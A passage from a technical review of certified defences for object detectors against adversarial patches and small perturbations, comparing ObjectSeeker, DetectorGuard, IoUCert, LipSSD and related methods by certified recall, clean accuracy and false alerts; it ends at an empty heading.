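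The main contribution of *IoUCert* is a more exact way to bound the IoU. Detectors such as SSD and YOLO predict the centre and width of a box, while the IoU depends on its edges. *VerifIoU* (2024) was an earlier method for detecting a single runway, and it left YOLO and the removal of duplicate boxes to future work. It bounded the IoU from a separate range for each edge, which permits boxes that the detector could never output. Suppose the true box runs from pixel 50 to pixel 150, and the detector always predicts the correct height and a width of 100, but the centre may lie anywhere from 70 to 130. The left edge then ranges from 20 to 80 and the right edge from 120 to 180. Separate ranges allow a box from 80 to 120, which has an IoU of 0.40 and fails at a threshold of 0.5. The detector could not output that box, because it is only 40 pixels wide. With the correct width, the worst case is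 a shift of 30 pixels and an IoU of 0.54, so the detection passes. *IoUCert* applies the limits on centre and width together and finds the exact worst case by checking at most 169 boxes.

On runway images of 128 by 128 pixels, the verifier proved 40 of 50 detections by an SSD model robust to brightness changes of up to 0.1 and found counterexamples for the other 10. It took about 12 minutes per image. To make verification feasible, the team replaced some of the detector's layers with simpler ones. The tighter IoU bounds avoided much of the splitting but took longer to compute, so overall performance was similar with the older bounds.

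A patch would be much harder to verify than a uniform brightness change, which has only one free number. A 32-by-32 colour patch has 3,072, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1, and the patch could be in any of 9,409 positions in a 128-by-128-pixel image. For a small YOLOv3 model, a brightness query took 191 seconds on average. At that speed, checking every position separately would take about three weeks per image, and the much wider ranges would probably leave many cases undecided. Verifying larger detectors is impractical even for small changes. Liu and colleagues estimate that basic bound calculations for a YOLO model with 640-by-640-pixel images may need more than 5,000 GB of memory.

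Liu and colleagues therefore work with random samples. Let $D$ be a distribution of small changes to an image. They want to establish that

$$P_{x' \sim D}\bigl(\text{some output box has the right label and IoU} \ge \tau\bigr)\ \ge\ 1 - \alpha$$

with confidence of at least $1 - \beta$. The method first runs the detector on random samples to estimate the range of its raw outputs. An optimisation program then checks whether non-maximum suppression, the usual removal of duplicates, could discard every good box for any output in that range. If it finds such a case, further samples help determine whether the detector can come close to producing it. With 37,000 samples in total, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about 2%.

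Random sampling suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, but an attacker does not choose a patch at random. Suppose a patch works only if each of its 3,072 values falls in the correct half of its range. A uniform random sample would match it with probability $2^{-3072}$, yet an attacker who has computed the pattern can print it. A sampling test with random patches could easily have passed the YOLOv2 detector that Saha and colleagues attacked, since only their computed patch did any harm.

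Brückner and colleagues call these probabilistic certificates unsound, which is correct if the certificates are read as covering every possible change. Liu and colleagues don't claim that they do, and say that their method gives no deterministic guarantee. When they tried a million random changes, between 98.6% and 100% of the detections they had certified were robust, depending on the model and radius. The title of their paper is still easy to misread, because "certifying" elsewhere in this field usually means covering the worst case.

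*LipSSD* limits how fast a detector's output can change. A network $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every change $\delta$. If each layer has a constant of at most 1, the whole network does too. Lébé and colleagues rebuild most layers of an SSD detector in this way, but they leave the part that predicts box positions unconstrained and keep the usual removal of duplicates. They therefore have no bound on how far a box can move, and they state that their detector is not certified.

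*LipSSD* is still much more robust than an ordinary SSD in measured attacks. On KITTI, an attack of norm 1 designed to make objects vanish reduced the ordinary SSD's mAP from 79.8% to 32.7%, while *LipSSD* fell only from 76.8% to 75.9%. On PASCAL VOC, an attack of norm 3 reduced the ordinary detector from 78.7% to 2.2% and *LipSSD* from 56.6% to 37.4%, but *LipSSD*'s clean mAP was 22 points lower. A fully changed 32-by-32 patch can have a norm 18 times larger than the VOC attack. Even with a complete proof and $L = 1$, such a patch could change the outputs by up to 55, so a certificate would require the score for "person" to lead by a correspondingly large margin.

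### Newer patch certificates for classifiers

Two searches of preprints, one limited to 2024 onwards, found no patch certificate for object detectors that is newer than ObjectSeeker. The searches were narrow, so one may exist. Patch certificates for classifiers have continued to develop, and some of their ideas could apply to detectors.

*CertMask* (2025) uses geometry to construct a set of masks that is guaranteed to cover every allowed patch, with a controllable amount of overlap. Its certification computation grows linearly with the number of masks, whereas *PatchCleanser* has to check every pair of masks. ObjectSeeker wouldn't benefit from this reduction in computation, because its certifier already runs the detector only once per mask, but it could benefit from fewer or better-placed masks.

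Square masks might leave more of an object visible than ObjectSeeker's masks do, and fewer of them might be needed. In an image of 620 by 620 pixels, 36 square masks, each 145 pixels wide and placed every 96 pixels, are enough for at least one to cover any patch 50 pixels wide. ObjectSeeker uses 120 masks by default. If the patch is at the centre of a square object that spans pixels 200 to 400 on each axis, the square mask that covers it leaves an L-shaped 53% of the object visible. The best of ObjectSeeker's masks leaves a strip containing 30% of the object.

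ObjectSeeker's IoA proof would need no change, because it holds for masks of any shape. But the designer would again have to know the patch size in advance. ObjectSeeker's masks already handle unknown patch sizes, which *CertMask* lists as a direction for future work.

HiCert, a method by Zhou and colleagues, certifies some images for which the classifier's prediction changes with the mask. Under the rule that *Minority Reports* uses, an image of a dog can fail certification because a single mask hides the dog's head. HiCert also certifies some images that the classifier labels incorrectly even without a patch.

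ObjectSeeker needs this less because it ignores the masks that fail. The idea would be more useful for a detector that uses masks to raise alerts. Its designers would have to define disagreement between lists of boxes, then prove that whenever a patch leaves an object without any overlapping box, some disagreement remains and triggers the alert. For an object that the detector misses even on the clean image, they would first have to decide what counts as harm.

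### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

The certificates described so far start from a clean image, but the image a car receives on the road may already contain a patch. *MRCert* gives a classifier a certificate for the image it actually receives, using an argument from Yatsura and colleagues (2023). Suppose a defence's label for the received image would provably stay the same after any further change to one patch-sized region. Replacing the attacker's patch with the original pixels is one such change, so the label must be the one the defence would have returned for the clean image.

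Earlier masking defences can't provide this proof for an attacked image. Their test requires the label to stay the same with and without masks. If a patch changes the label from "stop sign" to "speed limit", the mask that covers the patch changes it back, so the labels differ and the test fails. *MRCert* instead looks for one mask after which adding any three more doesn't change the label. Three are needed because the proof must cover a second patch as well as the one that may already be in the image.

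On ImageNet, with images 224 pixels wide, the results depend strongly on the size of the patch:

| Share of clean test images | 16-pixel patch | 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Correct label and a certificate on the clean image | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| Correct label and a guaranteed certificate on every attacked version too | 38.7% | 15.6% |

PatchCURE, an earlier masking defence, certified more of the clean images (63.5% and 53.4%) but cannot certify an image once a patch has changed its label. Against real attacks, *MRCert* returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images the undefended classifier got wrong with the smaller patch, and 24.8% with the larger one. Certifying the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card.

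The certificate holds only if the image contains at most one patch within the stated size. It guarantees only that the label matches the one the classifier would give the clean scene. If the classifier would misread the stop sign without a patch, the attacked image can receive a certificate for the wrong label.

Part of this idea would carry over to ObjectSeeker, because its proof doesn't require the starting image to be clean. The certifier could run on a camera image, with one of the reported boxes in place of the true box. If the box passed for every allowed patch location, it would pass for the real patch's location, wherever that is. The detector must then have found an object of that class, overlapping the reported box, in a view with the patch blanked out. An attacker could therefore get a nonexistent pedestrian certified only if the detector also found one there with the patch blanked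 out.

But he could block it for a real one. When the certifier checks a location in the opposite corner from the real patch, none of ObjectSeeker's masks covers both. The patch therefore stays visible in every view that masks that location, and it may hide the pedestrian in all of them. Combining two masks at a time would produce views that cover both regions, but would raise the number of different views from 120 to about 4,600.

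Certifying reported boxes also doesn't help a pedestrian whom the detector misses. A classifier always returns a label, so users can treat a missing certificate as a warning about that image. When a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box at that position to certify, so users get no such warning.

### Tasks closer to detection

Semantic segmentation avoids this difficulty by giving every pixel a class label. A hidden pedestrian appears as pixels with the wrong label, and the system can mark the pixels whose labels have no certificate. According to *MRCert*, Yatsura and colleagues adapted a patch defence for classifiers to segmentation and introduced certification after deployment in the same work. Lébé and colleagues also mention segmentation certificates based on Lipschitz constraints, but those concern changes spread across the image.

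A certified segmentation model could replace the objectness map that Xiang and Mittal use in DetectorGuard. The system would raise an alert if a large group of "person" pixels had no box. The defender would have to prove that, for each patch location, enough pixels inside the pedestrian's true box keep their label. This is easier than certifying the same pixels against every location, because the pixels that keep their label may differ from one location to another. Segmentation could not replace the detector, because two people standing side by side form a single region of "person" pixels. A defence that has to return one box per person would still need a proof that it separates them correctly.

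*PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies multi-label classifiers, which list the classes present in an image, such as "car" and "person", but not their positions. The certificate gives a lower bound on the precision and recall of that list under any allowed patch. This is close to what ObjectSeeker guarantees in the worst case, when one box covers the whole image, except that the bound on precision also limits false labels. To extend *PatchDEMUX* to detection, a designer would have to prove a position for each object and account for several objects of the same class, because the label "person" remains correct even if a patch hides one of three pedestrians.

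## Measuring how many objects are certified

Certified recall is the number of objects with a certificate divided by the number of annotated objects in the test set. The denominator includes objects that the detector misses even without an attack. A certified recall of 58.9% against far-patches means that, for 58.9% of all annotated objects, no allowed far-patch can defeat the defence.

### Fixing the clean recall

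Certified recall depends on the detector's confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more boxes, so the defence can find and certify more objects. When Xiang and colleagues varied the clean recall of ObjectSeeker on VOC, the gap between clean and certified recall stayed about the same. With the detector YOLOR at 80% clean recall, certified recall for far-patches was 58.9%, a gap of 21 points. If that gap holds at 70% clean recall, certified recall would be about 49%. An operator could therefore gain about ten points by lowering the threshold, without improving the defence, but the detector would also produce more false boxes.

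Researchers report certified recall at a fixed clean recall, so CertR@0.8 means certified recall when clean recall is 80%. Fixing the confidence threshold instead would not make detectors comparable, because they use the confidence scale differently. For example, most boxes from a YOLO model might score below 0.95 while most from Faster R-CNN score above it. The figures for both defences use a clean recall of 80% on VOC and KITTI and 60% on COCO. On VOC, YOLOR's precision starts to drop quickly when recall exceeds 80%.

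On COCO, ObjectSeeker's certified recall stops rising once clean recall passes 70%. This happens because of the rule that sets $\gamma_m$, the confidence threshold for masked boxes, from $\gamma_b$, the threshold for base boxes. With the COCO settings for YOLOR, $\gamma_m$ falls with $\gamma_b$ until $\gamma_b$ reaches 0.4, after which $\gamma_m$ stays at 0.7. Lowering $\gamma_b$ further adds base boxes, which raise clean recall, but adds none of the masked boxes that the certificates depend on.

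### The published figures

Xiang and Mittal tested DetectorGuard against a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.6% of the image, on 500 images from each dataset:

| Dataset and clean recall | Base detector | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 80% | YOLOv4 | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| VOC | Perfect clean detector | 28.6% | 20.7% | 8.3% |
| COCO, 60% | YOLOv4 | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
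| COCO | Perfect clean detector | 11.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| KITTI, 80% | YOLOv4 | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| KITTI | Perfect clean detector | 32.0% | 11.1% | 2.1% |

Results with the simulated perfect detector show that a better base detector could add at most four points on VOC. YOLOv4 detects only 80% of the VOC objects but gets 86% as many far-patch certificates as the perfect detector. The objects it misses are therefore less likely than average to produce an adequate cluster in the objectness map.

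Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker against a square patch covering 1% of the image, with $T = 0$, and reran DetectorGuard under the same conditions. They used two base detectors, YOLOR and a Mask R-CNN built on a network called Swin Transformer ("Swin" below). Each cell gives the far-, close- and over-patch figures in per cent:

| Dataset and base detector | ObjectSeeker, labels certified | ObjectSeeker, labels ignored | DetectorGuard, rerun |
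|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 58.9 / 46.7 / 18.0 | 61.9 / 49.8 / 21.5 | 32.7 / 25.1 / 12.0 |
| VOC, Swin | 68.0 / 55.2 / 22.5 | 70.8 / 58.0 / 26.9 | 31.2 / 23.0 / 10.4 |
| COCO, YOLOR | 41.5 / 28.8 / 15.5 | 44.6 / 31.8 / 18.1 | 13.7 / 8.0 / 3.0 |
| COCO, Swin | 34.9 / 24.8 / 11.7 | 37.5 / 27.4 / 14.2 | 11.4 / 6.8 / 2.4 |
| KITTI, YOLOR | 82.3 / 48.9 / 10.3 | 82.6 / 49.0 / 10.3 | 24.2 / 8.3 / 0.7 |
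| KITTI, Swin | 68.8 / 43.7 / 10.5 | 69.0 / 43.8 / 10.6 | 23.9 / 8.3 / 0.7 |

When labels are ignored, ObjectSeeker certifies about two to six times as many objects as DetectorGuard on VOC and COCO. On KITTI, it certifies about 15 times as many in the over-patch setting, but only because DetectorGuard certifies almost none there.

Xiang and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker's over-patch figure is identical to its figure for a patch anywhere in the image, probably because of the shape of the masks. If a patch touches the right side of a car, and the detector still finds the car after the defence blanks everything to the right of some line, the same mask also removes any patch further to the right. The attacker therefore gains nothing by moving the patch away from the car. For an engineer who can't rule out a sticker on the object itself, the over-patch figure is the relevant one. On KITTI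 with YOLOR it is 10.3%, an eighth of the far-patch figure.

For DetectorGuard, an object is certified against a patch at any location only if it is certified in all three categories of patch location. With YOLOv4 on VOC, at most 7.5% of objects meet this condition.

ObjectSeeker's 82.3% on KITTI can exceed the clean recall of 80% because a certificate requires less overlap than a clean detection. Suppose the detector draws a box of the right size 40 pixels too far to the right of a square object 100 pixels wide. With an IoU of 0.43, the object counts as missed on the clean image. If the detector draws the same box on a masked image, ObjectSeeker's lower bound on IoA is

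$$L = \frac{0.6 \times 6{,}000 - 0.4 \times 4{,}000}{10{,}000} = 0.20,$$

which is enough for a certificate at $T = 0$. A detector that misplaced every box in this way would have a clean recall of zero, yet ObjectSeeker could certify every object against far-patches. Dividing certified recall by clean recall therefore doesn't give the share of detected objects that ObjectSeeker protects. It does for DetectorGuard, whose certifier accepts only objects that the system detects correctly on the clean image.

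### Requiring more of the object

At $T = 0$, a box that touches the edge of a pedestrian is enough. To summarise stricter requirements, Xiang and colleagues averaged certified recall over different values of $T$, using YOLOR on VOC. The average has a useful interpretation. If $L^*$ is the overlap that the certifier can guarantee for an object at the worst patch location, or 0 if it can guarantee none, then

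$$\int_0^1 P(L^* > T)\,dT = \mathbb{E}[L^*],$$

where the probability and the mean run over all objects in the test set. Dividing the average by certified recall at $T = 0$ gives the mean guaranteed overlap for a certified object. The last column is approximate, because the published averages come from a limited number of thresholds:

| Patch location | Certified recall at $T = 0$ | Average over $T$ | Mean guaranteed IoA per certified object |
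|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 58.9% | 34.5% | 0.59 |
| Close | 46.7% | 25.7% | 0.55 |
| Over | 18.0% | 4.35% | 0.24 |

ObjectSeeker's default filtering threshold of 0.6 caps the guaranteed overlap at 0.6, and the far-patch certificates come close to that cap. A robot that needs half of each obstacle covered ($T = 0.5$) would lose few of these certificates. The over-patch certificates are much weaker, guaranteeing coverage of only about a quarter of the object on average, and few would remain at $T = 0.5$.

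Certifying IoU also limits the size of the box. The ObjectSeeker variant that does this works only against far-patches:

| Dataset and base detector | IoA above 0 | IoU above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 58.9% | 48.3% |
| VOC, Swin | 68.0% | 34.9% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| COCO, Swin | 34.9% | 28.6% |

YOLOR loses 11 points on VOC and only 4 on COCO when certification requires a reasonably accurate box, so it keeps most of its far-patch certificates. Swin certifies more VOC objects than YOLOR under IoA but far fewer under IoU, possibly because its boxes shift more when part of the scene is blank. An engineer who chose a base detector by IoA could therefore pick the wrong one for a task that needs object positions.

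### Changing the patch

Xiang and colleagues raised the patch size from 1% to 10% of the image without changing the defence. Certified recall fell gradually for over-patches, because a larger patch hides more of the object, but barely changed for far- and close-patches. A plausible reason is that ObjectSeeker's masks can remove a patch beside an object however wide the patch is.

The far-patch result for large patches needs some caution, though. In a square image, a square patch covering 10% of the area is 32% as wide as the image, and it must also be more than 10% of the image's width away from the object. An object in the centre that is more than 17% as wide and as high as the image leaves no room for such a patch. The published certification algorithm checks every allowed location and certifies the object if none fails, so it would automatically certify an object with no allowed locations.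 If the evaluation counted such objects, part of the far-patch figure at large patch sizes would not measure the defence's robustness.

DetectorGuard is also insensitive to patch size when the patch is far from the object, and shrinking a patch that is close to or over the object raises certified recall surprisingly little. Xiang and Mittal reduced the patch from 32 by 32 to 8 by 8 pixels, a sixteenth of the area. With the perfect clean detector on VOC, certified recall rose by only 2.0 points for close-patches and 2.8 for over-patches. A patch can affect every cell whose 33-pixel square it touches, which is 8 by 8 cells for the larger patch and 5 by 5 for the smaller, so the evidence it can erase shrinks much less than its area.

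Shape matters only when the patch can touch the object. For ObjectSeeker with YOLOR on VOC, Xiang and colleagues kept the patch at 1% of the image and varied its aspect ratio:

| Long side divided by short side ($n$) | Over-patch certified recall, ratio $n$:1 | Over-patch certified recall, ratio 1:$n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (square) | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 19.2% | 18.3% |
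| 16 | 21.3% | 18.3% |

The far- and close-patch figures changed by at most 0.1 points. The square is close to the worst shape for the defender, but the 1:4 rectangle is worse, leaving only 16.8% of objects certified. At most 16.8% of objects are certified against an attacker who can choose any of the nine shapes, and the share could be lower if different shapes defeat different objects.

### Small objects

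A patch that may go anywhere can cover a small object completely, and no defence can find an object that isn't visible. Xiang and colleagues report that 9.7% of VOC objects and 47.2% of COCO objects are smaller than 1% of the image. These shares help separate the objects that nobody could certify from those that ObjectSeeker fails to certify:

| Share of all objects (YOLOR, 1% patch anywhere) | VOC | COCO |
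|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the patch | 9.7% | 47.2% |
| Certified with the correct label | 18.0% | 15.5% |
| Larger than the patch, without a certificate | 72.3% | 37.3% |

The last row assumes that every certified object is larger than the patch. This is only roughly true, because a long, thin object can have a smaller area than a square patch and still stick out on both sides.

Small objects explain little of the shortfall on VOC. The detector finds 80% of VOC objects on clean images. Subtracting the small objects and the certified ones from that 80% leaves at least 52% of VOC objects that are detected without an attack, too large for a 1% patch to cover completely, and uncertified. The patch may hide the only recognisable part of some of these objects, but a better method could probably certify many of them. On COCO, the same subtraction leaves nothing, because clean recall is only 60%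 and almost half of all objects are smaller than the patch. ObjectSeeker certifies about 29% of the objects larger than the patch on COCO and 20% on VOC, so COCO's lower overall figure comes from its many small objects.

Far-patches never cover the object, so size alone does not make certification impossible. Even so, YOLOR's certified recall is 21 points below clean recall on VOC and 18 points below on COCO. Since a mask that removes a far-patch normally leaves the whole object visible, the remaining causes are the loss of the surrounding scene, which detectors use as context, and the higher confidence that ObjectSeeker requires of masked boxes. Lowering that requirement raises certified recall but also admits more false boxes on clean images.

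Small objects are harder to certify against close-patches because the masks are coarse. ObjectSeeker's vertical lines are about 3% of the image's width apart, so the nearest line that misses a patch beside the object may cut into the object by almost that much. In a square image, a square object covering 1% of the pixels is 10% as wide as the image and can lose up to a third of its width. KITTI images are more than three times as wide as they are high, so a square object covering 1% of the pixels is only 5.5% as wide as the image and can lose more than half its width. This may help explain why YOLOR's figure on KITTI drops from 82.3% for far-patches to 48.9% for close-patches.

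An average over all objects hides large differences between classes. Xiang and Mittal found that DetectorGuard's certified recall closely follows the average object size in each class. Against close-patches it reached about 60% for dogs in VOC, roughly three times the figure for all classes. They argue that large objects matter more in practice, because missing a nearby object is more serious than missing a distant one. This is reasonable for a slow robot, but a fast car has to detect a pedestrian early enough to brake, when the pedestrian may occupy very few pixels.

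The threat model also fixes the patch's share of the image, whereas a printed patch has a fixed physical size and takes up less of the image as it gets farther away. A shirt print that covers a fifth of a person's bounding box does so at any distance. The figures for a 1% patch are therefore too optimistic when the person fills 40% of the image, because the print covers 8% of the pixels, and too pessimistic when the person fills 2%, because it covers 0.4%.

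### Comparing figures from different evaluations

Dividing ObjectSeeker's 58.9% by DetectorGuard's own 24.6% suggests a 2.4-fold improvement on VOC. The rerun, with labels ignored for both, gives 1.9. On KITTI, the error goes the other way: the original figures suggest a factor of 2.7, and the rerun gives 3.4. The two evaluations differ in several ways:

| | DetectorGuard's evaluation | ObjectSeeker's evaluation |
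|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.6% of the image | 1% of the image |
| Images | 500 per dataset | About 5,000 each for VOC and COCO, 1,500 for KITTI |
| Over-patch | Patch wholly on the object | Any patch pixel inside the object's box |
| Far-patch | At least 8 cells away | More than 10% of the image away |
| Base detectors | YOLOv4, Faster R-CNN, perfect clean detector | YOLOR, Swin |

Eight cells correspond to at least 64 pixels, or 15% of the width of a 416-pixel image. ObjectSeeker's far category therefore includes some patches that Xiang and Mittal would call close.

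Some differences between the original DetectorGuard results and the rerun are hard to explain. A larger patch and a broader definition of over-patch should both lower certified recall, but on VOC the over-patch figure rose from 7.5% to 12.0%. The far-patch figure rose to 32.7%, above the 28.6% for a perfect clean detector, so a better base detector can't explain the increase. Sampling error may contribute. If the 500 VOC images contain about 1,200 objects, the 28.6% has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points, and more if objects in the same image tend to pass or fail together.

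Another possible cause is that the two evaluations counted different objects. Xiang and Mittal report that 15.2% of VOC objects are smaller than 0.6% of the image, yet in the later evaluation only 9.7% are smaller than 1%. These figures can't both be true of the same objects measured in the same way. DetectorGuard pads images to a square, which reduces each object's share of the pixels, but for ordinary photographs this effect is too small to explain the difference. VOC also marks some objects as difficult, and the usual scoring rules leave them out. If only the earlier evaluation counted them, it would have had more small objects and a lower certified recall.

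Results for other tasks on the same datasets are even less comparable. *PatchDEMUX* reports certified robustness on COCO and VOC but counts class labels rather than objects.

### What a missing certificate means

With YOLOR on VOC, 82% of objects lack a certificate that covers every location of a 1% patch. An object is counted as uncertified if the proof fails at even one of thousands of locations. An attacker may be able to hide fewer than 82% of objects, because a failed proof doesn't show that an attack exists. Showing that an object is vulnerable requires a patch that hides it. Xiang and Mittal also point out that a real attacker may have access to only a few locations.

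The proof can also fail for an object that no patch could successfully attack, because both certifiers make cautious assumptions about what a patch can do. Certified recall is therefore a lower bound on the share of objects that would still be detected under the worst attack.

Published attack results don't yet give a matching upper limit. Zheng and colleagues benchmark DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker against real patches, but they measure AP0.5 for people. That measure penalises false boxes and requires an IoU above 0.5, so ObjectSeeker could return a valid partial box and get no credit. Their patches are also universal, so one pattern has to work on many images, while a certificate covers patches designed for a single image. A direct comparison would require attacking the uncertified objects one by one and counting those left without any overlapping box.

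### Reading a reported figure

ObjectSeeker's 58.9% is for one square far-patch covering 1% of the image, using YOLOR on VOC with labels certified, $T = 0$ and a clean recall of 80%. The table shows how the figure changes when one of these conditions changes, and so what to look for in any reported certified recall:

| Question to ask | Effect on the 58.9% |
|---|---|
| Where may the patch go? | 46.7% if it may be close to the object, 18.0% if it may be anywhere |
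| What size and shape is the patch? | Almost no change for far-patches, but 16.8% to 21.3% for over-patches of different shapes |
| How much of the object must the box cover? | 0% for $T$ of 0.6 or more |
| Does the guarantee limit the size of the box? | 48.3% for an IoU above 0.5 |
| Does it cover the class label? | 61.9% if it does not |
| Which base detector? | 68.0% with Swin |
| Which dataset? | 41.5% on COCO at a clean recall of 60%, 82.3% on KITTI |
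| At what clean recall? | About 49% at 70%, if the gap stays constant |
| At what image resolution? | 58.4% at 640 pixels and 41.2% at 320, using 40 masks |

The reader should also check how many patches the threat model allows, how many images the evaluation used, whether an alert counts as success, and what clean average precision and false alert rate accompany the figure.

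## Measuring the cost on clean images

Most images a deployed detector processes contain no patch, so a certified defence also has to work well on clean images. Researchers measure the loss in accuracy by comparing the AP0.5 of the defended detector with that of its base detector. With YOLOR as the base detector and certified labels, ObjectSeeker lowers AP0.5 from 94.3% to 92.9% on VOC and from 70.3% to 69.3% on COCO. DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 lowers AP0.5 from 92.9% to 92.4% on VOC, but also raises an alert on 4.0% of the clean images.

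Xiang and colleagues measured both defences with the same base detectors:

| Dataset and base detector | Undefended AP0.5 | ObjectSeeker, labels certified | ObjectSeeker, labels ignored | DetectorGuard, rerun | DetectorGuard's false alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 94.3% | 92.9% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 5.2% |
| VOC, Swin | 93.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 3.6% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 70.3% | 69.3% | 69.8% | 69.6% | 2.4% |
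| COCO, Swin | 69.6% | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.2% | 1.4% |
| KITTI, YOLOR | 93.2% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 0.2% |
| KITTI, Swin | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 0.1% |

DetectorGuard lost less than one point on clean images in Xiang and Mittal's own tests, but in the rerun it lost 1.3 points on VOC with YOLOR and 1.1 with Swin. The ObjectSeeker variant that certifies IoU loses slightly more accuracy than the standard version. Its AP0.5 on VOC is 92.8% with YOLOR and 92.0% with Swin.

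### False alerts and how they enter AP

The false alert rate is the share of clean images on which DetectorGuard wrongly reports an attack. Like certified recall, it depends on the base detector's confidence threshold, so Xiang and Mittal report it at a clean recall of 80% for VOC and KITTI and 60% for COCO:

| Dataset | False alerts, perfect clean detector | False alerts, YOLOv4 | False alerts, Faster R-CNN | Points of AP0.5 lost, perfect clean detector | Points lost, YOLOv4 | Points lost, Faster R-CNN |
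|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 0.9% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| COCO | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| KITTI | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

When the defense raises an alert, it outputs no boxes for that image. Xiang and Mittal therefore count all the image's objects as false negatives when they calculate AP, and count no true or false positives. For the perfect clean detector, the loss in AP equals the share of all objects that are in images with alerts. On VOC, the defense raised alerts on 0.9% of the images, which contained about 0.7% of the objects.

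For a real detector, AP falls by much less than one would expect from the false alert rate. Suppose YOLOv4 finds 83% of the objects with 95% precision at some confidence threshold, and false alerts remove all boxes from images that contain 4% of the objects. Recall drops to about 80%, but precision hardly changes because the correct and incorrect boxes in those images disappear together. Lowering the threshold slightly brings recall back to 83% and reduces precision a little. AP averages precision over recall levels, whatever threshold produced them, so it reflects only that small loss of precision.

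Lowering the threshold also reduces the number of alerts, because the base detector then returns more boxes, which account for more of the active cells in the objectness map. An operator who raises the threshold to avoid false boxes gets more false alerts instead.

Xiang and Mittal attribute false alerts mainly to the classifier misclassifying background as an object. Their figures support this for COCO and KITTI, where the perfect clean detector triggers about as many false alerts as the real ones. On VOC, however, the false alert rate rises from 0.9% to 4.0% when YOLOv4 replaces the perfect detector, so most of the VOC alerts seem to come from real objects that YOLOv4 missed and the classifier found. In those images, DetectorGuard correctly detects that a box is missing but then withholds all the others.

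The false alert rates also help explain why certified recall differed between the original evaluation of DetectorGuard and the rerun. On VOC and COCO, YOLOR in the rerun had more false alerts and higher far-patch certified recall than YOLOv4 had originally. On KITTI, it had fewer false alerts and lower recall. Swin differs from Faster R-CNN in the same way on all three datasets. A more active objectness map would raise both false alerts and certified recall, so the two evaluations probably produced maps with different levels of activity.

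### Leftover boxes in ObjectSeeker

ObjectSeeker never raises an alert and always returns every base box, so at a given base confidence threshold it can't find fewer objects than the base detector. It does lose precision on clean images, because some masked boxes survive pruning, and most of these are duplicates or cover only part of an object. If a detector returns 100 boxes of which 95 are correct, two incorrect leftover boxes reduce its precision from 95.0% to 93.1%.

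Confusion between similar classes explains part of the loss. If the detector labels a half-hidden motorbike "bicycle", that masked box stays in the output because pruning does not match it with the "motorbike" base box. Ignoring labels during pruning removes such boxes, which recovers 0.3 points on VOC and 0.3 to 0.5 on COCO. It makes almost no difference on KITTI, probably because the evaluation merges all objects into three classes that are easy to tell apart.

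Precision-recall curves plot precision against recall as the confidence threshold changes, so they show where on the confidence scale the loss occurs. On VOC, the curve for ObjectSeeker with YOLOR stays close to that of YOLOR alone and is slightly below it where precision exceeds 85%. DetectorGuard's curves are also close to those of its base detectors.

Xiang and colleagues plotted a third curve for ObjectSeeker without pruning, and its precision is very low. In the earlier example, an object could produce 78 masked boxes in addition to its base box. At most one of these 79 boxes can count as correct, which gives a precision of about 1%.

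### Settings that trade clean output for certificates

Both defences have settings that raise certified recall at the expense of clean performance:

| Setting | Change that raises certified recall | Effect on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard: activity threshold $\theta$ | Lower | More false alerts, lower AP |
| DetectorGuard: window size | Smaller | More false alerts, lower AP |
| DetectorGuard: active cells needed for a cluster | Fewer | More false alerts, lower AP |
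| ObjectSeeker: number of lines $k$ | Higher | AP falls by less than 0.5 points |
| ObjectSeeker: confidence threshold for masked boxes $\gamma_m$ | Lower | More incorrect boxes, lower precision |
| ObjectSeeker: filtering threshold $\tau$ | Higher | More leftover duplicates, lower AP |

A lower $\theta$ makes it easier for both real objects and misread background to form clusters. Larger windows show the classifier more of the image, but a patch is more likely to overlap them. A patch that corrupts 8 by 8 cells touches 225 of the 1,681 windows when each window is 8 cells wide, and 529 of 1,089, or almost half, when each is 16 cells wide.

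The clustering step's two settings are the number of active cells required and the distance within which they must lie. Under Xiang and Mittal's definition, raising the distance makes clusters easier to form, because a larger radius takes in more cells, yet they write that raising either setting makes clusters harder to form. With the default distance of 3, a cluster needs 24 of the 29 cells within reach to be active. At a distance of 4, it would need 24 of 49, so both alerts and certificates should become more common. At a distance of 2, only 13 cells are within reach, fewer than the 24 required, so DetectorGuard could never raise an alert or certify an object. An engineer should therefore check on real data which way this setting works.

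In ObjectSeeker, using more lines leaves more of each object visible beside a patch, but also produces more masked images and more chances for a stray box. Beyond $k = 30$ the gain in certified recall is minimal. To protect against two patches, Xiang and colleagues also combined 40 single masks into pairs, which produced about 530 different masked views per image. AP0.5 was 94.4% both with and without this defence, but they used only 200 images, so a small loss could have gone undetected.

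Both measures are very sensitive to $\gamma_m$, because a lower value keeps more low-confidence detections of partly hidden objects, both correct and incorrect.

The filtering threshold $\tau$ involves a similar trade-off. In the earlier example, a correct base box covered 75% of a partial box, which is enough to delete the partial box at $\tau = 0.6$. At $\tau = 0.8$, the partial box stays and counts as a false positive on the clean image, but the overlap this box guarantees under attack rises from 0.14 to 0.22 of the object.

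### Choosing the settings on validation data

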